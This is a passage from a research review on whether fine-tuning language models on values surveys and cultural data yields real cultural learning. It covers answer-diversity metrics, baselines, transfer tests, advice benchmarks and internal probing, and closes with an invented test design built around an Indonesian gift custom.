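| Tulu 3 70B, preference training on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised training on the survey | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, preference training on the survey | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Always each question's commonest answer | 52.6% | 0 | – |
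| Always each country's commonest answer | 63.2% | 0 | – |

The bottom two rows show the accuracy of two rules for comparison. Survey training raised Qwen's accuracy by more than 14 points, but only to the level of a rule that ignores the persona. Tulu, the most accurate model, scored exactly halfway between the two rules.

Comparing the models with majority baselines is a demanding test, because the baselines use real answers to the test questions and the models had never seen those answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) leaves out majority baselines because nobody running a new survey would have the answers yet. They are still useful for judging models on a finished test.

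Tulu's ratio averaged 0.50 but varied widely by country. It was between 0.70 and 0.87 in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, compared with 0.25 in Kenya, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. Yet Tulu was more accurate for Nigeria (60.9%) than for Great Britain (53.5%), so someone reading only the accuracy figures would think it represented Nigerians better than Britons.

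Cultural fine-tuning caused only part of this gap. The pre-trained Llama model that Tulu is built on gave overly varied answers everywhere, with a ratio of about 1.2 in both the five Western countries and the other seven. The first stage of ordinary instruction training cut the ratio to 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 in the others. Tulu's later survey training lowered the ratio in the non-Western countries to 0.33. Qwen showed little or no gap at any stage.

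#### Attempts to restore the spread

Most of Ziaei's tests used a temperature of zero, which could exaggerate the loss. Raising it to 1.0, where the model samples from its unaltered probabilities, hardly helped the two preference-trained models. Tulu's ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51 and Qwen's from 0.62 to 0.65, with almost no change in Wasserstein distance. These models gave nearly all the probability to one answer, so sampling rarely produced a different one. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1.0.

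Mixing in another model had a larger effect. A program sent a random 5% of the questions to the Qwen model without survey training and the rest to the tuned Tulu. On the 8,005 answers kept for this test, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, and accuracy dropped by 1.3 points. Nigeria's spread ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Some of the added variety is probably error, since Qwen alone was right only 39% of the time, but the Wasserstein distance would not have fallen if all of it were error.

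Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning with a reward based on the human distribution. The reward for each answer was the share of real people who gave it, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. In the 60:40 group, yes would get 1 and no would get 0.67, so a model maximises its reward by always saying yes, even though the reward is calculated from the whole distribution. As expected, Qwen's spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

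### Evidence that fine-tuning can preserve variety

Fine-tuning made the models' answers less varied, but also closer to what people had said. The Wasserstein distance fell in every supervised and preference-trained run, because the models had often answered at the wrong end of the scale before training. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Qwen matched the respondent 9.9% of the time before supervised training and 60.6% afterwards.

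Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) provide stronger counter-evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They fine-tuned four small models on individual people's answers to three surveys, including 53 World Values Survey questions in 22 countries. They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same question, from the same demographic group, are identical. If a share pₖ of the group gives answer k, this chance is Σpₖ², which is 0.52 for the 60:40 group. They then divide the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too alike. For the 60:40 group, a model that always answered yes would score 1 / 0.52 = 1.92.

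| Model | Before training | After training on all the World Values Survey data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.02 | 1.01 |

These figures are medians over groups and questions. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could make a model worse: Qwen3.5 2B started close to the human level, but its ratio on the American General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before recovering. CultureLLM looks risky by comparison because it uses only 500 questions per culture, each with a single approved answer.

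A model that swapped the 60% and the 40% would also score a ratio of 1, so that score doesn't prove that the answers are right. Skobelev and colleagues therefore compared the models' shares directly with the human ones and found that they had also moved much closer. They also checked the ratio against people whose answers they had not used in training, and it stayed between 1.03 and 1.08. But they tested no new questions, so the models may have learned how opinion divides on these 53 questions without being able to predict it on others.

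#### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers read the answers. Skobelev and colleagues used the probability the model gave to each option, while Zhang and colleagues took its single most probable answer. A model that perfectly reproduces a 60:40 split looks uniform when the evaluator records only its top choice. The models in *Aligned but Flattened* may therefore have kept more variety than the diversity score indicates, and checking their option probabilities would show whether they did.

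Supervised training minimises the average of −log p, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people who give each answer. With enough varied data, it should therefore push the model towards 60:40 when people split 60:40. (Ziaei writes that this kind of training leads a model towards the average answer, but that is true of training that minimises squared error.)

Preference training has a different target. Ziaei paired each person's own answer, as the better one, with a different answer that someone else had given. In the 60:40 group, yes beats no in 60% of the pairs. Working through the DPO formula, the model that fits these pairs best has

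odds of yes after training = odds before × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Ziaei set β to 0.05, so the exponent is 20 and the odds grow about 3,300-fold. A model that began at 50:50 would end up saying yes 99.97% of the time. A short training run won't get that far, but it moves in that direction, which would explain why a higher temperature restored so little. Skobelev and colleagues likewise point out that preference training can leave a gap in diversity that more data will not close.

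Their result also counts against a simple version of the low-rank explanation. They trained with rank-16 LoRA adapters, which can change each weight matrix in at most 16 directions, and the models still reached the human level of variety.

### Should the answer for one persona vary?

A persona leaves out most of what shapes a person's opinions, so the best single guess for each persona will always vary less than real people do. Ziaei estimated how much less by grouping real respondents whose personas would have been the same apart from their exact age. The variance of the answers splits into two parts:

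total variance = variance between the groups' averages + average variance within the groups.

A model that gave each group's average answer would reproduce only the variance between groups. Its spread ratio would be about 0.31, the square root of that variance's share of the total. By this standard, Tulu's overall ratio of 0.50 is not low. But its ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are below the estimates for those countries (0.31, 0.38 and 0.33), and Ziaei concludes that the model failed to reproduce differences that the personas supported.

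That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the models gave whole-number answers rather than predicting averages. If the share of people answering yes ranges from 60% to 90% across a country's groups, yes is the most likely answer in every group, so the correct spread is zero. If the share ranges from 49% to 51%, the most likely answer changes between groups even though they barely differ. It would be fairer to compare the models' spread with the spread of the most common answers in the same groups of real people.

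How much variety is enough depends on the model's purpose. A survey simulator has to reproduce the division of opinion, including opinions its developer dislikes. One of Ziaei's questions asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale where 1 means never. An assistant giving advice should say "never" to everyone, but a survey simulator should match the range of real answers. The tuned Tulu answered 1 for all 1,544 people, while the average real answer in Kenya was 3.44. This fails as a simulation of Kenya and would badly mislead a researcher studying domestic violence.

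An assistant also shouldn't give different users different facts because people disagree about them. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) sorts requests by the kind of variation that would be useful. A model asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country should always name the same one. Explanations of why Isaac Newton is famous can emphasise different facts, and suggestions for a Mother's Day gift can reflect different outlooks.

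*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that what they wanted from an assistant varied much more than the responses of 21 models. But an assistant that varied its answers at random would serve them badly. If 40% of Egyptians ignore a table custom, an assistant that tells a random 40% of visitors to ignore it will embarrass some of them. If it instead tells every visitor that Egyptians are divided on the custom, each answer includes both views, but a spread ratio does not measure variety within an answer. A low ratio on a survey is therefore a warning sign for an assistant, and evaluators need free-text answers, like those behind AlignCultura's failure counts, to find out whether it stereotypes people.

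### The checks to run

A tuned model can be compared with three simple rules. The first always gives the most common answer to each question, and the second gives the most common answer in the respondent's country. Both take these answers from one half of the respondents and are scored on the other half. The third looks up the most common answer among people with the same age, sex, education and country. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this lookup on 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries. The lookup was right 38.8% of the time, while four models without survey training scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when they gave single answers. If a tuned model can't beat the lookup, its answers add nothing to what the demographic details already predict.

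Evaluators can calculate the spread ratio for both the fine-tuned model and the base model, using option probabilities or many samples at a temperature of 1.0. It is best reported for each country and question, because high and low ratios cancel out in an average. The original Qwen's average of 0.73, for example, included 0.10 on the importance of family and 1.20 on wife-beating. A low ratio does little harm where people nearly all agree, as they do about family. The Wasserstein distance is also worth reporting, because answers can have the right spread but be centred on the wrong options.

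**Distance between personas.** Two people from different countries often disagree for reasons unrelated to their countries, and the diversity score in *Aligned but Flattened* includes this disagreement. The score should be corrected by subtracting the disagreement between people from the same country, which leaves the difference between the countries. Zhang and colleagues do not make this correction. The invented example below applies it to a yes-or-no question.

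| Share answering yes in countries A and B | Source of answers | Disagreement between countries | Disagreement within countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | Real people | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 60% and 40% | Each country's commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 60% and 55% | Real people | 49% | 48.75% | 0.25 points |
| 60% and 55% | Each country's commonest answer | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

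Majority answers can therefore exaggerate the difference between two countries if they fall on opposite sides of 50%, or erase it if they fall on the same side. The distance between personas should match the human figure in the last column, so more distance isn't always better. Chen and colleagues found that models with no survey training also exaggerate differences between groups. On the World Values Survey questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.5 times the real one. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, answers differed across education levels by less than 5 percentage points among real people and by 74 in the model.

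Their model figures come from only about 90 personas per question. Small groups look further apart by chance, so an evaluator should calculate the human figure from groups of the same size. If the base model exaggerates the differences between countries, some reduction in those differences after fine-tuning is an improvement. Fine-tuning has flattened them too much if the tuned model's figure drops below the human one.

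## Checking whether gains carry over to new questions, tasks and conversations

A tuned model can pass all of these checks on one set of questions and still fail when the wording or the task changes. Whether or not language models understand anything in the human sense, an evaluator can say a model grasps a norm if it applies the norm correctly in new wording, in a situation the training data did not describe and in a different kind of task. The model should also stop applying the norm when a user says they do things differently. A model that has only learned a benchmark will fail at least one of these tests. Researchers have tested models on new questions far more thoroughly than on new tasks or in open conversation.

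### New questions, countries and surveys

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned seven open models to predict how a country's answers to a World Values Survey question divide among the options. They trained on 150 questions in 46 countries, then tested on about 60 other questions, mostly about politics, and on countries left out of training. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so identical distributions score 1.

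As a control, they also replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Test | Before training | After, wrong country named | After, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, new African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar questions, new medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
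| New questions, new African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New questions, new medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

The gains clearly extend to new questions and new countries, but most of them appear even when the prompt names the wrong country. Before training, the average with a wrong country was 0.599, and naming the right one raised it by 0.014. After training, naming the right country raised the average by 0.037. The model's increased sensitivity to the country therefore accounts for only 0.023 of the 0.210 gain, or about 11%. Some of the rest may be real knowledge of how people in most places answer, but that isn't knowledge of a particular culture.

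The other six models show the same pattern. Across all seven, the right country added an average of 0.005 to the score before training and 0.026 afterwards. The paper's text gives the second figure as an average drop of 16.7%, which its results don't support. Llama's large gain is also due in large part to its low starting point. The version without conversational training started at 0.765 and reached 0.812, and all seven models finished between 0.801 and 0.826.

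Cao and colleagues also shuffled the order of the answer options, which lowered the tuned Llama's average from 0.823 to 0.782. They consider this drop small, but it is slightly larger than the drop from naming the wrong country.

The test furthest from the training data used a different survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Llama's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 in ten countries from the training set and from 0.613 to 0.755 in the medium-GDP countries. It picked the majority answer 56–57% of the time, compared with 45–47% before. This rules out memorised answers, but the Pew results lack the wrong-country control, so we can't tell how much of the gain is specific to a country. The same uncertainty applies to Bielik's improvement on a religion question after training on other topics.

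### From survey answers to other tasks

People who fine-tune on surveys usually hope to change how the model behaves on other tasks. *From Surveys to Narratives* tested this by having its ten cultural adapters classify 68,607 texts as offensive or not. The gain described earlier, which came partly from fewer invalid answers, was for the Llama model without conversational training. The conversational version's share of invalid answers fell from 21.2% to 10.8%, but its average score also fell, from 30.0 to 28.0, or to 29.6 when the team averaged three training runs. Since it gave more usable answers without scoring higher, it probably became worse at judging whether texts were offensive. On Spanish texts, the adapter trained for Spanish-speaking culture scored 25.9, compared with 39.1 for the untuned model.

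Adding NormAd's etiquette stories to the training data raised Llama's average from 29.6 to 40.9 but barely changed Gemma's (39.2 to 40.0) or Qwen's (48.1 to 47.7). A developer who had tested only Llama would have wrongly concluded that the stories help models in general.

The evidence that the stories made the adapters more culturally distinct is also mixed. After the stories were added to the training data, the average score of a culture's own adapter rose from 76% to 89% of the best adapter's score for Llama, and from 92% to 94% for Qwen. But ten identical adapters would all tie for best and score 100% on this measure, so Qwen's high figure could mean that its adapters hardly differ. Subtracting the average score of the other nine adapters from that of the culture's own adapter would avoid this problem. Llama's adapters also ranked higher on their own cultures after the stories were added,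 which gives the claim some independent support for that model.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that survey training can change behaviour, though they studied personal values rather than cultures. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten values, such as security and achievement, and trained models to rate one value as unimportant without changing their ratings of the others. They also trained a control model on the same prompts with its original ratings, so learning the format can't explain the difference between the control and the other models.

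On new statements about the target value, ratings fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on a six-point scale. The effect carried over modestly to a different task, in which the team gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Judgements moved in the expected direction by an average of 5.1 points for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B, on a measure that would reach 200 if a judgement reversed completely.

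The exception was conformity, whose ratings fell as intended while judgements moved slightly the wrong way in all three models. Nie and colleagues noticed that 74.5% of the conformity statements used words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" and "respect". When they rewrote the statements to describe actions, the average shift became positive in every model. Rewriting statements about other values in terms of restraint weakened their transfer. Many social norms are about restraint (don't contradict an elder, don't finish the food), so training data that only list prohibitions may transfer poorly. Nobody seems to have tested this on cultural norms.

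Two other studies had opposing results. In *The Art of Asking* (2025), culturally adapted training prompts improved performance by 7% on culture-sensitive general knowledge questions and by 2% on culture-neutral ones, as one would expect from cultural learning. But the same prompts also outperformed another version of the training data by 9.8% in mathematics, so the benefit wasn't confined to culture. In *The Culture Funnel* (2026), further training on culture-rich data changed accuracy on five multilingual benchmarks by between −5.0 and +0.2 points.

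### Knowledge, values and norms can move separately

Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, asked whether properties of the training data predict cultural performance. They fine-tuned small LLaMA, Mistral and DeepSeek models on 9 Arabic, 10 Japanese and 13 Chinese datasets, one at a time, and tested each model separately on cultural knowledge, values and norms. They also measured each dataset's features, such as vocabulary range, repetition and similarity of meaning, and condensed these into three components.

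No component consistently predicted performance across models and tests. In Arabic, the first component correlated at 0.85 with LLaMA's score on one knowledge test, while the second correlated at 0.82 with Mistral's score on another and at 0.78 with DeepSeek's score on a values test. Thirteen Arabic tests, three models and three components give 117 such correlations, of which about six would look significant by chance.

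A more direct experiment compared models trained on the examples that scored highest or lowest on a component with models trained on the same number of random examples. Across all languages, the models trained on selected examples did better in 85 comparisons, did worse in 62 and tied in 123. For the third Arabic component, both the highest- and lowest-scoring examples usually beat the random ones, which is hard to explain if the component measures something that improves training data. One selection of Chinese examples raised LLaMA's results by 24% of the observed score range and lowered Mistral's by 11%.

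These comparisons are all between tuned models, so they don't show whether tuning improved knowledge, values or norms over the untuned model. But they give developers good reason to test all three, and to repeat the tests after changing the model. A gain on one type of test for one model is poor evidence of gains on other types of test or in other models. Khan and colleagues similarly found that one or two value dimensions are poor predictors of the rest.

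### Free-text advice and conversation

Very few studies compare a model's open-ended cultural advice before and after fine-tuning. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) offers the most informative comparison. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 situations from 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas. A model either picks one of two actions or writes advice, and two model judges check the advice against the documented norm. The judges agreed with human labels about 86% of the time.

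Untuned models did much better at choosing an action than at giving advice. Given only the country, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right action 75.6% of the time but gave suitable advice only 58.2% of the time. *CultureForest* (2026) warns that tests with visible answer options can inflate estimates of cultural competence, and that models often fail by misapplying norms they have learned.

Arif and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on model-written advice for 67 countries and kept eight countries out of training. They also tested the models on prompts that state a norm, which may be true or false. They trained a second version of each model on false statements as well, with answers that corrected them. The table gives the percentage of suitable advice.

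| Model | Country only, familiar countries | Country only, new countries | True norm stated, new countries | False norm stated, new countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 58.6 | 60.2 | 91.5 | 17.1 |
| Tuned on advice | 70.4 | 67.0 | 99.5 | 6.3 |
| Tuned on false norms too | 70.1 | 68.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, untuned | 63.9 | 62.5 | 93.8 | 15.7 |
| Tuned on advice | 73.9 | 70.5 | 99.8 | 4.1 |
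| Tuned on false norms too | 71.5 | 70.4 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, untuned | 73.7 | 73.7 | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Tuned on advice | 78.2 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 18.3 |
| Tuned on false norms too | 76.8 | 74.4 | 88.8 | 93.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved advice by 4.5 to 11.8 points in familiar countries, and between 58% and 80% of that gain carried over to new ones. It also made the models more likely to go along with a prompt that contradicted the documented norm. After training, Llama followed the norm only 6.3% of the time in such cases. A developer who tested only with prompts that named the country would report better cultural knowledge and miss that a user with a mistaken belief now gets worse advice.

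Training on false norms fixed this, but oddly, Llama then gave suitable advice more often when the prompt included a false statement about the country (85.9%) than when it only named the country (68.2%). This is probably because the false statement shows which issue matters. If the prompt mentions opening gifts immediately, for example, the alternative is easy to guess. The model still has to tell false statements from true ones, and it may do so using knowledge of the country or patterns in how the benchmark phrases false norms. An evaluator could test which by taking a statement that is false of one country and true of another, and changing only the country's name.

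*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests conversation over several turns by simulating users from 58 groups in ten East and Southeast Asian countries. The user reveals relevant details gradually, and the model has to work out the cultural constraints, including taboos given only to the simulated user and the judge. The team fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 27,860 conversations with perfect scores and measured helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 5.

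| English conversations | Llama 3.1 | SEA-LION v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.70 → 3.06 | 2.28 → 2.23 |
| Honesty | 3.16 → 3.05 | 3.01 → 3.10 |
| Harmlessness | 3.23 → 3.19 | 3.19 → 3.30 |
| Average | 3.03 → 3.10 | 2.83 → 2.88 |

The gains in the users' own languages were just as small, at 0.09 and 0.03. Accuracy on seven cultural multiple-choice tests rose by 0.9 and 0.5 points. Tan and colleagues reasonably call the results a proof of feasibility. GPT-5 mini wrote the assistant's side of the training conversations, simulated the users and judged the answers, so even Llama's helpfulness gain may partly reflect a style closer to GPT-5 mini's. The team compared the judge with human raters on the training-style conversations, but not on answers from the tuned models.

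### Evidence from inside the models

If fine-tuning teaches a model about a culture, its internal activity should change in a way that affects its answers. Few studies have examined the same model before and after cultural training.

Arif and colleagues first looked at why untuned models accept false norms. They blocked the model from reading the false statement while it answered. Suitable answers rose from 25.5% to 88.9% in cases where Llama could identify the right advice from the country alone, but only from 7.3% to 13.9% in the other cases. In the first group, the false statement had overridden knowledge the model already had. A low score can therefore come from how a model weighs information, in which case adding more cultural facts would not help much.

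They then tested how well the models' internal activity separated true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three untuned models scored 0.67 to 0.85. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the scores (0.72 to 0.87), while training on false norms raised them to between 0.94 and 0.98. Erasing the stated norm also affected the answers of the models trained on false norms less than before. Training on false norms therefore changed how the models handle a claim, but this measurement can't show whether they check the claim against cultural knowledge or react to its phrasing.

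Almheiri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify Arab countries from Qwen2.5 7B's internal activity. After they fine-tuned Qwen on examples from the United Arab Emirates, only that country became easier to identify, but Qwen's accuracy improved on questions about all the countries. They read this as targeted learning with wider benefits. The result also fits the simpler explanation given earlier, that the examples mostly taught Qwen how to answer multiple-choice questions, because accuracy rose even for countries whose internal representation had hardly changed.

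A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) reports that a tuned model mentions a country's norms while reasoning, and concludes that the model has internalised them. But the model beat the best other tuned model by only 0.53 and 0.70 points, and a model can learn to mention norms without using them. A correct cultural detail may also be only a word association. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) found that 46% of the foods one model linked to cultures came from memorised pairings in its original training data. The model also produced "kimono", a memorised item for Japan, when asked about Korean clothing.

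Researchers can sometimes shift a model's values without retraining it by directly altering its internal activity, as *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) does. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from a shift on a cultural map alone that the model has learned anything new.

### Where the two readings part

Several results that memorisation doesn't explain support the view that the gains are real learning. Tuned models predict answers to a different survey more accurately, respond more to the country's name and give better written advice about countries they never trained on. Nie and colleagues' models changed their moral judgements even compared with a control trained in the same format.

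Even if these gains are real, they may have little to do with culture. Most of the survey gain remains when the wrong country is named. American examples helped Qwen with Arab culture as much as Arab examples did. Survey training halved Llama's invalid answers without improving its judgement of offensive language, and the gains in open conversation are tiny.

They would disagree most about the new countries in CultureLens. Training may have taught the models to draw on knowledge they already had, or it may have taught them a style, such as being more formal and indirect, that happens to suit many countries. Untuned models lean towards English-speaking norms, so a general push away from those norms would improve the average. The results for norms that favour directness could show which explanation is right. If the tuned model gives worse advice in places where people expect blunt feedback,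 it has learned a style. If its advice improves there too, that would count against the sceptic's explanation that it learned only a style.

### One norm through a transfer test

CultureLens records that people in Indonesia generally don't open a gift as soon as they receive it. The four invented prompts below test this norm, and each is less similar than the last to a training example that states it.

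| Test | Prompt | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "In Indonesia, do people usually open a gift as soon as they receive it?" | No |
| Paraphrase | "Is it customary in Indonesia to wait before unwrapping a present?" | Yes |
| Advice with a hint | "My in-laws in Surabaya are coming to my birthday, and my aunt always brings a wrapped present. What should I do when she hands it to me?" | Thank her and set it aside for later |
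| Advice to someone who rejects the norm | "We're in Surabaya, but my family always opens presents straight away, and everyone coming enjoys it. Help me plan that part of the party." | Help plan the opening |

The paraphrase reverses the correct answer from no to yes, so a model that has only learned to say no will fail it. The third prompt doesn't mention customs. In the fourth, the user describes what their guests like, so a lecture on Indonesian etiquette would be unhelpful.

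A fifth prompt repeats the third but moves the party to a country where people commonly open gifts in front of the giver. Without this prompt, a model that generates the same advice to put presents aside for every country would appear to have learned about Indonesian customs.

| Direct question | Paraphrase | Hint | Rejection | Other country | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | It learned the wording of the question |
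| Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | It knows the fact but doesn't use it in advice |
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | It applies the norm to every Indonesian |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | It learned a general rule about gifts |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | It has a usable grasp of this norm |

In the first two rows, success with the user who rejects the norm means very little, because opening the present is probably the model's default advice. CCBench's high scores for norm-avoiding users also came from the model's default behavior. So success on the fourth prompt counts only if the model also passes the third.

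The third row describes a real risk for models trained to resist false claims. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that this training made their models less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario. To test competence as defined earlier, the evaluator can put the third and fourth prompts in one conversation, so that the user mentions the family's habit only after the model has advised waiting.

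A model can pass or fail on a single norm by chance, so the test needs a few hundred norms, including norms and countries absent from training. The base model has to answer the same prompts. In an invented example with 200 norms, the base and tuned models pass at these rates.

| Test | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 60% | 85% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 80% |
| Advice with a hint | 20% | 24% |
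| Advice to someone who rejects the norm | 90% | 78% |

The tuned model has learned many of the facts, and its results on the paraphrases show that it didn't just memorise sentences. But if it gained 18 norms and lost 10 on the hint test, the 95% interval for that 4-point rise is about −1 to 9 points, so there is no clear sign that it uses what it learned. It has also become worse at helping people who do things their own way.
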